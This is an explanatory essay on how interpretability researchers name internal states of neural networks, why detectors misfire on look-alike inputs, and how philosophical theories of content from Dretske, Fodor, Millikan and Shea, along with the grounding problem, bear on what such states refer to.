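# What a Model's Learned Concepts Refer To, and Why They Fire on Look-Alike Inputs

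## What is an internal representation, and what counts as a misfire?

An internal representation is a state inside a neural network that stands for something and that the network uses in its computation. A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on a very large set of numbers, called weights, which a training procedure adjusts until the program does well on examples. Engineers design the procedure, but they do not specify what the network should detect in an image or a sentence to reach its answer. Researchers in interpretability, the study of what happens inside such models, try to find this out after training. They have found states that respond to horses, to false statements and to signs that the model is being tested, and they name each state after what it responds to.

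People act on these names. For example, Google DeepMind runs small detectors on the internal states of its language model, Gemini, to catch requests for help with cyberattacks (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026, *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*). Such a detector misfires when it responds to an input that does not belong under its name, such as a security engineer's question about how to patch a flaw. A representation's target is the thing or property it is about. A look-alike is an input that resembles the target on the surface but is not an instance of it.

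### Activations, neurons and directions

A neural network processes its input in stages called layers. Each layer computes a list of numbers, called activations, from the list before it. The activations change from one input to the next, while the network's weights stay the same. In a language model, each layer computes one such list for every token, which is a word or a piece of a word. Machine learning researchers often call any list of activations a "representation", whatever it does. Harding's *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing* instead uses the stricter sense from philosophy of cognitive science, in which a representation carries information about something and helps to explain what the system does. Only the stricter sense allows for error, because a list of numbers can be wrong only if it is about something.

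A neuron in an artificial network is a single entry in the list of numbers. Researchers name a neuron after the inputs that make its number large. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, sets a stricter test for calling a neuron the "blue" neuron. The neuron's activation should be high at the word "blue" and near zero elsewhere, and changing it should push the model's output towards or away from blue things. Few neurons meet this standard. Many respond strongly to several concepts with no evident connection, which researchers call polysemanticity, so no single name fits them.

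This is one reason researchers moved from neurons to directions. A list of *d* numbers is also a point in a space of *d* dimensions, and a direction is an arrow in that space, written as another list of *d* numbers. Multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding up the results gives how far an activation **x** lies along a direction **w**. With **x** = (2, 1, 3) and **w** = (0.5, 1, 0), the answer is 1 + 1 + 0 = 2. A neuron is the special case in which the arrow points along one axis. A direction can combine thousands of neurons, and one neuron can contribute to many directions. Finding a direction for a concept does not show that it is the only one. For example, researchers have found a direction that steers a language model towards or away from refusing a request, but Barez and colleagues note that the model may also encode refusal in ways that nobody has identified.

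Directions do not come with names attached. There are two common ways of finding one, and they produce names in opposite orders.

A probe is a small classifier that researchers train on a model's activations to predict a property they have already named and labelled. To build a horse probe, they collect images, mark each as "horse" or "not horse", run them all through the model and store the activations from one layer. Without changing the model, they then adjust **w** and a constant *b* until the score **w**·**x** + *b* is high for the images marked "horse" and low for the rest, and check the result on images they held back. A cruder kind of probe, which *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples* (2026) includes in its comparison, needs no fitting. It averages the activations of the positive and negative examples separately, and scores a new input by which average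 it is closer to in angle. In both cases, the probe's name comes from the labels. Success on the held-back images shows that the label can be decoded from the activations. In *Position*, Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) argue that a good refusal probe supports the claim that refusal is decodable from a layer, but not the claim that the model represents refusal there.

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a second, smaller network that learns, without labels, to rebuild the first network's activations from a few components. These components are named only after training. *DECODE* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) describes the two steps. An encoder turns the activation **x** into a much longer list, **f** = ReLU(W_enc **x** + b_enc), where ReLU replaces every negative number with zero. A decoder then tries to recover the original as W_dec **f** + b_dec. Training rewards close reconstruction and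 penalises the use of many components, so typically fewer than 1% of the entries in **f** are nonzero for any one input. Each entry is an SAE feature with its own direction, a column of W_dec. Training the network to use few components may not yield one concept per feature.

An SAE's features come without labels, so someone has to name each one by reading the inputs that activate it. A feature that responds to "integral", "derivative" and "algebra" is named "mathematics", and one that responds to "freind", "adress" and "recieve" is named "typos". For images, *Beyond Interpretability* (2025) similarly counts how often a visual concept recurs among the pictures that activate a feature most. An SAE usually has between 16,384 and 262,144 features, too many for people to name by hand, so researchers use language models to propose the descriptions and often to grade them. As Joshi and colleagues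 point out, a good grade means the description predicts when the feature activates on new text, but it does not confirm what the feature does inside the model.

### Activation, target, use and name

Suppose researchers find a state in an image model and call it "horse". They can observe what activates the state by showing the model pictures and recording how strongly it responds to each. The state's target is what it is about, and philosophers disagree over what determines the target. How the model uses the state depends on later computation, such as whether the state affects the caption the model writes. The name is a label attached by a person or a program, and changing it would not change how the model runs.

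Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, note that researchers sometimes use "feature" to mean a component of the model, such as a direction, and sometimes a property of the input, such as a curve or a positive sentiment. Philosophers call the component the vehicle and the property its content. The sentence "the horse feature is active" can therefore mean that the component is active or that the input contains a horse. A misfire occurs when the component is active but the input contains no horse.

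A state can also be active without the model using it. Baker, Lange and colleagues (2026), in *Use and usability*, a joint paper by philosophers, neuroscientists and computer scientists, distinguish four conditions that a state can meet: it carries information, the information is useful for the system's goals, it is in a format that later stages could use, and later stages do use it. The signals leaving the retina carry information about which object a person is looking at, but that information needs much more processing before anything can act on it. A state might also hold relevant information in a usable format and have no effect on behaviour, even though a probe could read it with high accuracy.

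To test whether a model uses an internal state, researchers intervene on it. They change the state directly, leave the rest of the computation intact, and record what changes in the later computation or the output. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) describes the simplest intervention, ablation, which removes the state or sets it to zero. Joshi and colleagues use refusal as their example. Observation can show that certain activations predict refusal, but an earlier layer might encode another concept that drives both. Researchers can test whether the activations affect refusal by replacing them with a chosen value and comparing how often the model refuses before and after. The result holds only for the prompts tested and does not show that this is the only mechanism of refusal.

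Intervening on an internal state gives good evidence about whether the model uses it, but weaker evidence about whether we have named it correctly. If ablating the "horse" state removes the word "horse" from the model's captions, the state matters for captions about horses. But ablating a state that represents hoofed animals with long faces would give the same result.

### One thousand images, twenty of them donkeys

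Now suppose that the researchers test their horse detector on 1,000 images. It does not matter here whether the detector is a neuron, a probe or an SAE feature; it "fires" when its score passes a chosen threshold. (The figures are invented, to keep the arithmetic simple.)

| Images | Number | Detector fires on | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Horses | 100 | 95 | 95% |
| Donkeys | 20 | 15 | 75% |
| Everything else | 880 | 0 | 0% |
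| All non-horses | 900 | 15 | 1.7% |

A false positive occurs when the detector fires on something that is not a horse, and the false-positive rate is the share of non-horses it fires on. Over all 900 non-horses, that rate is 15/900, or 1.7%. The detector gives the right answer on 980 of the 1,000 images, so most people would see no reason to doubt its name. But over the donkeys alone, the false-positive rate is 15/20, or 75%.

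Both figures are correct. The average is low because donkeys make up only 2.2% of the non-horses, so results on them barely affect it. Without the donkeys, the false-positive rate would have been zero. The average also depends on the mix of images. On a farm with 100 horses and 100 donkeys, a detector with the same error rates would fire 170 times, 75 of them on donkeys. Twenty donkeys is a small sample, and the usual 95% confidence interval for 15 out of 20 is wide, from about 51% to 91%, but even its lower end is thirty times the average.

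Lowering the threshold would catch more horses and let in more donkeys, and raising it would do the reverse. To compare detectors without choosing a threshold, researchers often report the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). The AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen horse gets a higher score than a randomly chosen non-horse, with a tie counting as half. *On the evaluation of outlier detection and one-class classification* gives the reference values as 1 for a perfect ranking, 0.5 for a random one and 0 for a perfectly reversed one.

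AUROC hides errors on look-alikes as much as the false-positive rate does, because it still compares horses with random non-horses, which are rarely donkeys. A much worse detector could score all 20 donkeys above every horse, and every horse above the 880 other images. Its AUROC would be 0 for horses against donkeys, but 880/900, or 0.98, for horses against all non-horses, which many papers would report as excellent.

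The remedy is to score the look-alikes separately. Kramár and colleagues do this for their cyberattack probes, because malicious prompts closely resemble legitimate requests from people who defend computer systems. They list one false-positive rate for benign prompts unrelated to cybersecurity and others for "hard negatives", harmless examples that are easily mistaken for harmful ones. This only works for look-alikes that somebody has thought of, and the table above gives no information about mules.

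### Two explanations of the same fifteen firings

One explanation is that the model mistakes donkeys for horses. The state is about horses, and later layers treat it as a sign of a horse, but it is also active on fifteen donkeys. This is misrepresentation, an error by the model. Harding gives a language example in which a model wrongly judges the sentence "John danced waltzes across the room" to be ungrammatical, and a researcher suggests that it has treated the noun "waltzes" as a verb. On her account, a representation is incorrect, broadly, when it leads later stages to process an input as though it had a property it lacks. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) describes a similar case, in which a network that compares items registers two different ones as the same, which helps explain why its final answer is wrong.

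The other explanation is that the researchers made a naming error. The state may represent members of the horse family, or long-faced animals with hooves, in which case it activated correctly on the fifteen donkeys. The researchers saw many horses among the inputs that activated it, or trained a probe on the label "horse", and chose too narrow a name.

Baker and colleagues show that the same responses can support two accounts of what a brain area represents. People often see faces in electrical outlets. Suppose a brain area that responds to faces responds in the same way to outlets. If a state represents whatever it carries information about, the area correctly represents "face or outlet". If the area's task is to identify other people, the same activity misrepresents an outlet as a face. The two accounts differ only over what the area is supposed to do.

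The two mistakes need different fixes. Correcting misrepresentation means changing the model, perhaps by training it on more donkeys. Correcting a naming error only takes a better label, and retraining the model could damage a state that was working properly. Both mistakes can also occur together. If a state labeled "horse" represents the whole horse family but sometimes fires on large dogs, its label is wrong and it sometimes misrepresents its input. To tell which case the fifteen donkeys belong to, we need to know what the state represents, which we can't determine by counting how often it fires.

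## What makes an internal state stand for one thing rather than another?

The donkey puzzle is a version of one that philosophers have argued about since the 1980s. In their standard example, a person sees a cow at night and takes it for a horse. The brain state that normally responds to horses has responded to a cow. Most people would say that the state means "horse" and that the person has made a mistake. But if the state means "horse, or cow at night", it has responded to the kind of thing it stands for, and there is no mistake.

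Philosophers call this the disjunction problem because a disjunction is a category joined by "or", such as "horse or cow at night". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Theories of Mental Content* credits its best-known form to a 1984 paper by the philosopher Jerry Fodor. *Misrepresentation as a Barrier for Interp (Part I)*, an online dialogue written for interpretability researchers, also illustrates it with a brain state that responds to pictures of both the actress Halle Berry and a Halle Berry impersonator. Solving the problem requires some fact, besides the list of things that make the state fire, that includes horses in the state's meaning and excludes cows at night.

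### Why correlation leaves no room for error

The simplest theory is that a state represents whatever it carries information about. Yetman (2025), in *Representation in large language models*, gives the usual measure, called mutual information:

I(X, Y) = H(X) − H(X|Y)

H(X) is the entropy of X, the average surprise at learning its value. H(X|Y) is the average surprise that remains for someone who already knows Y. If knowing Y does not help predict X, the two are equal and the mutual information is zero.

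Suppose that a state in an image model fires on all 100 horses in a set of 1,000 photographs, on all 20 cows at night, and on none of the other 880. The mutual information between the state and "horse" is 0.39 bits. Between the state and "horse or cow at night" it is 0.53 bits. The second figure is higher because the state fires if and only if the photograph shows a horse or a cow at night, while one in six of the photographs that make it fire is not of a horse. If a state stands for whatever it carries most information about, then what it stands for will always include everything that makes it fire, and the state can never be wrong.

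A looser rule that accepts any mutual information above zero gives too many targets. The state would represent horses, but also hooves, saddles and probably grass. Baker and colleagues make this point about cells in the visual cortex that respond to a bright patch beside a dark one. On a purely informational view, such a cell represents an edge in the image, the boundary between two objects and a bit of surface texture all at once. They also describe a person wearing prism glasses that flip the image entering the eyes. This person reaches left for things on the right, but their visual states carry as much information about where things are as anyone else's, so information alone gives no reason to attribute the reaching to misrepresentation.

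Landau and Keren (2026), in *The Concept of Representation in ML*, point to a further ambiguity. An animal causes an internal state through a chain of other causes, including the reflected light and the image on the retina. The state correlates with every link in this chain, so correlation does not explain why it should be about the animal rather than the light. In an image model, the last link before the network is an array of pixels.

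*Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024) notes that probing fits naturally with informational theories of representation. Probing therefore shares those theories' problem. A horse probe's accuracy doesn't show whether the state stands for horses, for horses and some cows, or for a certain arrangement of pixels.

### Dretske: what the state is supposed to indicate

Fred Dretske did more than anyone to build a theory of meaning on information, but his notion of information made misrepresentation harder to explain. As *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* notes, it was factive, meaning that a signal carries the information that there is a fire only if there is a fire. If representing were the same as carrying information, misrepresentation would be impossible.

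Dretske's solution was that a state represents whatever it has the function, or job, of indicating. Feser (2010) illustrates this in a blog post with a doorbell. When a faulty doorbell rings by itself, people still take the ring to mean that someone has pushed the button, because the doorbell's job is to indicate that. A designer gave the doorbell its job, but Dretske thought that jobs could also arise naturally. His example was marine bacteria with tiny internal magnets. In the northern hemisphere, the magnets steer them down, away from surface water whose oxygen would kill them. A person holding a magnet above the bacteria can lead them up to their deaths, and arguably their sensor has then misled them. Similarly, if the brain state has the job of indicating horses, it fails at that job when it responds to a cow.

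It is hard to say what the job is. The bacteria's sensor could just as well have the job of indicating the direction of the local magnetic field, which it did correctly with the magnet overhead. And perhaps the brain state has the job of indicating horse-shaped outlines, in which case it is correct when it responds to the cow at night, because the cow has that outline.

Dretske's reply relied on learning. Suppose an animal recognises horses by their outline, smell and whinny, and can learn new signs. The signs change over time, and the only thing the state has indicated throughout is the presence of a horse. Slater, in *Naturalizing Semantics*, argues that this appeal to learning still fails to make error possible. If a cow had turned up at night during the learning period, the state would have fired then too. So even while the animal was learning, the state reliably indicated "horse or cow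 at night", although the animal never met such a cow. Godfrey-Smith (1992), in *Indication and adaptation*, also concludes that Dretske's combination of correlation and function does not produce representation, though he thinks its failures point towards a better theory.

For a neural network, the learning period is training, and a researcher who has the training data can search it for cows at night. If there are none, the state indicated only horses during training, and on Dretske's view its later response to a cow is an error. The researcher can also show a cow at night to the network as it was on the last day of training. If the state fires, the network already had the disposition that Dretske's critics cite against him. Neither test settles whether the state's meaning depends on what it responded to during training or on what it would have responded to.

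Wu (2026), in *The Presupposition Problem in Representation Genesis*, raises a different worry about the learning period: a system can learn to respond to an indicator only if its parts already stand in the right causal and functional relations, so Dretske takes for granted some of the organisation he set out to explain.

### Fodor: which response depends on the other

Fodor wanted a solution that did not rely on purposes or history. In his 1987 book *Psychosemantics*, he proposed comparing the two causal links. Horses make the state fire, and cows at night do too, but only because people can mistake them for horses. If horses stopped making the state fire, cows at night would stop as well, whereas horses would still make it fire if cows at night stopped. Because the link from cows depends on the link from horses and not the reverse, Fodor concluded that the state means "horse". He called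 this relation asymmetric dependence.

Appearances cause trouble for Fodor's answer. A horse, or a cow seen at night, makes the state fire by presenting a horse-like outline. If such outlines stopped making the state fire, neither animal would make it fire by sight. By Fodor's own test, the state therefore seems to mean "horse-like outline". He replied that people can recognise a horse in indefinitely many ways, from hoofprints to a friend's remark, so the other links do not all depend on a single appearance. But Manfredi and Summerfield (1992), in *Robustness without asymmetry*, argue that the theory fails to give the conditions Fodor promised, which were meant to be sufficient for content without using the notion of meaning.

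Fodor's theory is attractive for interpretability because a researcher could test it on a finished network without knowing its training history. Suppose a state responds to horses and also to cows at night. The researcher would copy the network twice and train the first copy a little further, until the state no longer responds to cows at night, then check whether it still responds to horses. She would train the second copy until the state no longer responds to horses, then check whether it still responds to cows at night. If the first copy still responds to horses and the second has stopped responding to cows, then the response to cows depends on the response to horses and not the reverse, as Fodor requires for the state to stand for horses.

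However, there are many ways to stop a state from responding to horses. Cutting its connection to an outline detector would also stop it from responding to cows. Adding a connection that suppresses the state whenever a glossy coat is visible would stop its response to horses in daylight without affecting its response to cows at night. The result depends on which change the extra training makes, while Fodor's theory concerns the change that would alter the least. Fodor acknowledges this kind of weakness in a footnote to a later paper, *Against Darwinism*, where he says that arguments about alternative possibilities depend mostly on the word "nearby", which usually gets little explanation.

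His answer about appearances is also harder to apply to an image model. A person can always learn one more sign of a horse, but a network with fixed weights accepts only images of a fixed size, so some definite, if enormous, set of images makes the state fire. Nothing in the theory obviously prevents the state from standing for that set.

### Millikan, and the frog that snaps at pellets

Ruth Millikan returns to history and purpose, but she focuses on a different part of the system. Theories of this kind are called teleosemantic, from the Greek word for purpose. They define a thing's function as the effect that natural selection, or a similar process, favoured it for, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* explains. A heart both pumps blood and makes a thumping noise, but its function is to pump blood because that effect explains why animals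 with hearts survived. A heart that stops still has that function but fails to perform it.

Millikan applied this to signals by separating the producer of a signal from its consumer, the part or animal that acts on it. Papineau, in *Teleosemantics*, illustrates the distinction with monkeys that have three alarm calls. They run into the trees at one call, look up at another, and look down at the third. Running into a tree helps a monkey survive if there is a leopard about, so the first call means that there is a leopard. It would mean this even if the callers were often wrong, because its meaning depends on the condition under which the listeners' response is useful.

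Suppose the brain's horse state prompts its owner to fetch a bridle. Fetching a bridle has been useful in the past because a horse was there, never because a cow was there in the dark. So the state means "horse", and the person at the window has made an error, which seems to be the right verdict.

The frog is a harder case. Frogs snap at small, dark, moving things, which around a pond are mostly flies, but they will also snap at a pellet that someone flicks past them. Fodor argues that natural selection cannot settle whether the state behind the snap means "fly", "food" or "small dark moving thing". If all the small dark things around the pond are flies, a frog that snaps at small dark things eats exactly as much as one that snaps at flies. Biologists may say that the mechanism was selected *for* catching flies, but the same frogs would have survived if it had been selected for catching small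 dark things. A human breeder differs from natural selection because she has a goal in mind. In Fodor's example, Granny breeds zinnias to sell at market, and the ones that sell best happen to have elaborate roots. She is selecting for price and not for roots, because price is what she is thinking about when she chooses which plants to breed.

The best reply is that "selected for" describes causes, not intentions. Snapping at flies kept frogs alive because flies are nourishing, not because they are small and dark. In a pond full of pellets, the snapping frogs would have starved. I think this reply defeats Fodor's claim that there is no fact to find, but it leaves two facts where the theory needs one. The flies being nourishing explains why the snap was useful, while their being small, dark and moving explains why the frog snapped. Millikan bases the state's meaning on its consumer, so for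 her it means something like "food", and the frog misrepresents the pellet. Other teleosemantic theories, including Karen Neander's, give more weight to the producer. On these, the state means "small dark moving thing", and the frog represents the pellet correctly. Harding notes that theorists in Neander's camp usually deny that an uncooperative environment makes a state a misrepresentation, so they would not count the frog's state as an error if its eyes worked normally.

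The same dispute applies to a network that writes captions for photographs. Earlier layers produce the horse state and later layers consume it. Training changes the network's weights to reduce the loss, a number that measures how far each caption is from the one a person wrote. On a consumer-based theory, the state stands for whatever had to be in the photograph for the later layers' use of the state to lower the loss. On a producer-based theory, it stands for something closer to the pixels, such as a certain outline.

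A researcher with the training photographs, their captions and some checkpoints (copies of the network saved during training) could partly determine why training preserved an internal state. At each checkpoint, she could ablate the state and measure how the loss changes. If ablation makes the captions worse for horses and better for cows at night, then training preserved the state because it helped caption horses, despite its effect on cows. This experiment is feasible when developers release the data and checkpoints, but outside researchers have neither for most commercial models.

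### Shea, and a creature with no past

Neural networks did not evolve, so if meaning depended on biological evolution, their internal states would have none. Donald Davidson's 1987 Swampman thought experiment raises the same issue with a more extreme case. Lightning strikes a swamp and by accident produces a molecule-for-molecule copy of a human being. The copy walks, talks and appears to recognise horses, but as the blog post *Swampman, Etiology, and Content* points out, it has neither ancestors nor a learning history. If only history can give a state its meaning, none of Swampman's internal states are about anything, which many people find hard to believe.

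An opposing intuition is that something in the past has to connect a representation with its target. A commenter on *Misrepresentation as a Barrier for Interp (Part I)* imagines a novelist whose murder mystery happens to match a real murder in every detail. The novel isn't about that murder, because the match is a coincidence. The commenter thinks that an optimisation process can provide the connection that the novel lacks.

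Nicholas Shea also appeals to history, but a shorter one. On his account, which Harding summarises, a state represents something when its correlation with that thing helps to explain how the system performs a "task function", meaning a robust pattern of behaviour that selection or learning has stabilised. Landau and Keren report that Shea answers Davidson by saying Swampman has no settled representations when he steps out of the swamp, but acquires them once he starts to interact with the world and learn from success and failure. On this view, a person who has learned from experience to find, ride and feed horses has a state about horses, whatever her ancestors did. It is an error when a cow at night triggers that state, because the state's correlation with horses, not cows, explains her success in those tasks.

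Training fits this account well because it is a history of feedback that stabilises whatever lowers the loss. A copied network fits too, since it exists because the original did well in training. The equivalent of Swampman would be a file of random numbers that happened to match a trained network's weights. It would write the same captions, and no test of its behaviour or activations could distinguish it from the trained network. Shea's answer to Davidson would apply to it only if it went on learning, and most networks in use have fixed weights. Anyone who finds it absurd that two identical files could differ in what they represent has a reason to reject historical theories altogether.

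A more practical difficulty is that modern networks are trained in stages. Harding points out that a language model first learns to predict text and is then tuned for a different objective. A state that formed because it helped to predict text about weapons may later survive because it helps the model to refuse requests. Shea's theory needs a task to determine what a state stands for, and here there are at least two. A researcher can identify the tasks, but has to decide which one her explanation is about.

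### Harding's three conditions

None of these theories has won general agreement. In the blog post *Was Psychosemantics a Failure?*, a philosopher recalls three colleagues with ties to Rutgers University, where Fodor worked, telling him it was accepted wisdom there that nobody had solved the disjunction problem. He disagreed and thought Dretske, Millikan and Fodor had made important progress.

Harding offers interpretability researchers a way to proceed without choosing among the competing theories. She uses three conditions that most of those theories share in some form: the activations must carry information about a property, the system must use that information to perform its task, and it must be possible, at least in principle, for the activations to misrepresent the property. She describes these as building blocks for a theory of representation, not a strict definition. She includes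 misrepresentation because researchers want to explain failures as well as successes. A state could be wrong because earlier layers malfunctioned, or because the inputs had changed since training while every layer worked as usual.

Yetman accepts versions of the first two conditions but rejects the requirement that misrepresentation be possible. He imagines a map of Toronto that shows the highways correctly and gets everything else wrong. A driver who stays on the highways will do as well with it as with a perfect map. Another driver has a perfect map but holds the compass the wrong way round, and reliably gets lost. So, he argues, a map's accuracy or inaccuracy does not by itself explain whether a driver succeeds. I find this convincing as a point about explanation, but less convincing as an argument against Harding's condition. She requires only that a state *could* be wrong, as the Toronto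 map is about the side streets, and she allows that a wrong state will not always harm performance.

Chalmers (2025), in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, holds that two kinds of principle determine what a state is about. Information principles concern the state's causes, and use principles concern its effects. In a footnote, he suggests that the possibility of misrepresentation is more a test that any theory of content should pass than a principle for determining content. The horse detector shows why he is right. If it fires on a tractor, it is wrong whether it means "horse", "member of the horse family" or "long-faced animal with hooves". Requiring the possibility of error therefore does not settle which of these it means, but it does rule out the crude correlation theory, on which the detector would mean "horse or tractor".

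That leaves information and use as ways to settle what a state stands for, and Chalmers doubts that either is enough alone. Information works well for perception but badly for abstract concepts such as addition or democracy. Use works better for abstract concepts but often fits several candidate meanings. In one of his examples, researchers located the activations that lead a language model to complete "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Paris", then altered the model so that it answered "Rome". The altered model also advised people who wanted to see the tower to fly to Rome, which suggests that the change affected something like a belief about where the tower is. But when prompted with "Rome has a tower called", it did not answer with the Eiffel Tower. If the state's meaning depends on its use, the use here is too narrow for the state to mean "the Eiffel Tower is in Rome", and it is not obvious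 what narrower claim would fit.

In the captioning network, how the later layers use the state would distinguish between some of the candidates for what it stands for. The layers are treating the photograph as one of a horse if they respond to the state by writing "horse" and mentioning a mane, but not if they write "a large animal in the dark". A researcher can observe this in any network whose activations she can read and change, even without access to its training.

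### What was the state optimised for?

The two speakers in *Misrepresentation as a Barrier for Interp (Part I)*, John and Steve, think that interpretability research faces the disjunction problem without recognizing it. With most of its methods, researchers look for a state that is active if and only if horses are involved. But networks make mistakes, so a network's true horse state would sometimes be active when no horse is involved. A researcher relying on correlation would think this state had several unrelated meanings, and she might discard it and keep looking for a cleaner one that does not exist.

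John concludes that researchers need to look at the pressures of training and ask what a state was optimised for as well as what it does. He isn't sure this is the right approach, but he says it deals with misrepresentation, which correlation does not. Suppose a researcher looked up how the captioning network's training set had treated cows at night. A theory based on training history would imply a different answer in each of the following cases.

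| Cows at night in the training set | Effect of firing on them | Verdict on a later firing |
|---|---|---|
| Present, captioned "cow" | Raised the loss | Error |
| Present, wrongly captioned "horse" | Lowered the loss | Correct |
| Absent | None | Unclear |

When the captions say "cow", the theory works as John hopes. Training pushed against the response and failed to remove it.

Suppose the people who wrote the captions mistook cows for horses, and the network learned to do the same. Under the theory, this oddly counts as a success, because training rewarded it. Mendelovici (2012), in *Reliable Misrepresentation and Tracking Theories of Mental Representation*, raises a general objection of this kind against Dretske, Fodor and Millikan. Physical objects might have no colours, and everyone's colour experiences might always be wrong in the same way. Theories that define a state's content by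 what it tracks have trouble allowing for such a consistent error. A defender could reply that the network's state represents whatever the captioners would call a horse, rather than horses, in which case researchers who label it "horse" have mislabelled it.

The case with no cows at all is probably the most common, since look-alikes tend to cause trouble when training did not cover them. A commenter on the dialogue points out that past selection can't settle this case, because if none of a person's ancestors ever saw a cow at night, nothing selected against responding to one. He proposes looking at future selection instead. If a friend says "that was a cow, you can tell from the horns", and the state stops responding to such cows, then it was malfunctioning before. A researcher could imitate this by training the network further and seeing whether the response fades. But whether it fades depends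 on the photographs and captions she chooses, and it is strange for a state's present meaning to depend on later training.

Another commenter doubts that training optimises individual states to pick out single categories. Training rewards the output of the whole network, which could recognise horses perfectly using a state for "horse or night cow or submarine or a back leg of a tarantula", as long as there were enough such states in a suitable arrangement. For example, suppose one state fires on horses and submarines, and another fires on horses and tarantula legs. If a later layer writes "horse" only when both fire, the captions will be right. Neither state is about horses alone, and it is not an error when either fires on something else. To discover this arrangement, a researcher would have to trace how the later layer uses the two states, because knowing what the network was optimised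 for would not reveal it.

The most direct challenge to the dialogue comes from a commenter who thinks that purposes are irrelevant. He argues that only the predictions that follow from a label such as "horse" can be right or wrong, not the label itself. If someone takes the shape in the field for a horse, he confidently expects to see a horse when he shines a torch on it, so he is wrong if he sees a cow. If he had expected brown fur or black and white patches with equal probability, "horse or cow at night" might accurately describe what his state means. The commenter also wants to call perceptions right or wrong when nothing of evolutionary importance depends on them, as when someone mistakes a comet for a star.

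A researcher can measure how later layers use the state. In the invented example, the state fires on 120 photographs, of which 100 show horses. If a later layer responds with a probability of 83% for "horse" and 17% for "cow", it is accurately using a state that means "horse or cow at night". If it gives 99% to "horse", it is using the state as a sign of horses alone, and it will be wrong about one time in six rather than the one in a hundred that 99% implies. The dialogue has a similar example, a network that cleans up noisy images and turns a dim picture of a cow into a picture of a horse. A researcher could compare its output with a photograph of the same field in daylight, and neither test needs the training data.

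The commenter has in effect proposed a use theory in which the relevant use is prediction. Its weakness, which other use theories share, is that it must still explain why an expectation of seeing a horse is about horses. For a network, this chain of explanation ends at the output, which consists of pixels or words that anyone can check against what came next. I think this makes the prediction test the most practical of the proposals for image models, where a bad prediction about the picture is usually also a mistake about the scene.

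A language model can predict text correctly while saying something false about the world, and the prediction test measures only how well it predicts the text. As Steve observes in the dialogue, a model that writes "the earth is flat" may be predicting the next word well. If the text so far comes from a forum of people who believe the earth is flat, that sentence is what we should expect next.

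## Can a model trained only on text refer to things in the world?

The captioning network receives pictures of horses, but a language model trained only on text receives just the word "horse" among other words. If the model has an internal state that responds to text about horses, researchers will probably name that state "horse". They would then be assuming that the state can be about the animals, and not just about how English speakers use the word.

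In 1990, the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad asked how symbols inside a system could be about anything without a person to interpret them. This is the symbol grounding problem, and he raised it about an older kind of AI that manipulated symbols by explicit rules. As the philosophers Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023) recount in *The Vector Grounding Problem*, Harnad imagined someone trying to learn Chinese from only a Chinese-Chinese dictionary. The learner looks up one string of shapes and finds only more strings to look up, a cycle Harnad called a merry-go-round. Language models compute with lists of numbers, or vectors, instead of symbols, but it seems no easier to explain how a list of numbers could refer to a horse. Coelho Mollo and Millière call this version the vector grounding problem.

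In 2020 the linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller argued that a system trained only on linguistic form, the marks and sounds of language, cannot learn meaning. In their thought experiment, two castaways on neighbouring islands send each other telegraph messages through an undersea cable. An octopus taps the cable, learns which signals tend to follow which, then cuts the cable and answers both castaways itself. The octopus has never seen a coconut, so its signal for "coconut" seems to have meaning only for the castaways.

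Bender and Koller expected the octopus to fail if someone asked how to build a coconut catapult. Coelho Mollo and Millière point out that language models often answer such questions plausibly, so in their version the castaways may never discover the switch. That version doesn't predict what a text-trained system will get wrong, and leaves only the intuition that even a perfect mimic's messages would mean nothing by themselves.

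### Five things people call grounding

Coelho Mollo and Millière distinguish five things researchers may mean when they say that a model is or isn't "grounded". Referential grounding connects a representation to what it is about, as a map of Paris is about the city. Sensorimotor grounding connects the word "horse" to representations of how horses look and how riding feels. Relational grounding connects "horse" to other words, such as "mare" and "gallop". Communicative grounding is the work two speakers do to make sure they mean the same thing. Epistemic grounding connects a word to stored information, such as a database entry.

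Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that only referential grounding solves the problem, because each of the others connects one representation to another. Linking "horse" to "mare" doesn't determine what either word refers to. Two speakers can settle on a shared meaning only if their own representations already have meanings, and a database entry needs interpreting just as a word does. In a later revision, they make an exception for words like "and", whose meaning may consist entirely of the inferences people draw with them.

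Sensorimotor grounding is the hardest to dismiss, and it was Harnad's own solution. Coelho Mollo and Millière argue against it by imagining an implant that records everything a person perceives and does from birth. Engineers train a network to predict the next few seconds of recordings from millions of people. The network's representation of horses would have rich links to sights, sounds and movements. But the network would still learn by predicting the next item in data that people had produced, and it would have no more direct contact with horses than a language model has.

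The example may not persuade a reader who is sure that the recording network refers to horses, since that reader could conclude that the kind of data matters. Coelho Mollo and Millière accept that the recordings would contain far more information about the world than text does, but they treat this as a difference of degree.

### How training might connect a state to horses

The published version of *The Vector Grounding Problem* (2026) sets two conditions for referential grounding, both taken from teleosemantic theories such as Millikan's. An internal state must carry information about something in the world, and it must have acquired the function of carrying that information through a history of selection.

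Text-trained models can meet the information condition fairly easily, because people who write about the world have mostly dealt with it or learned from others who have. For example, Coelho Mollo and Millière cite a study in which Liétard and colleagues tried to predict the coordinates of cities and countries from language models' representations. The predictions were better than chance for every model, and better for larger models than for smaller ones. The models are connected to these places through other people's writing, but most people are connected to enriched uranium in the same way and can still talk about it.

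The function condition is harder to meet. A language model first learns to predict the next token, and whether a prediction is right depends on the text, not on the things the text describes. Coelho Mollo and Millière's main argument therefore concerns a later stage, in which developers tune the model on people's preferences. In their simplified example, judges compare pairs of answers and choose the more truthful one. Training then makes the chosen answer more probable and the rejected one less probable.

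Suppose the judges prefer "horses can sleep standing up" to "horses always lie down to sleep". They prefer it because of a fact about horses. If a state in the model helps it give such answers by carrying information about horses, tuning will preserve the state for that reason, and carrying that information will become the state's function.

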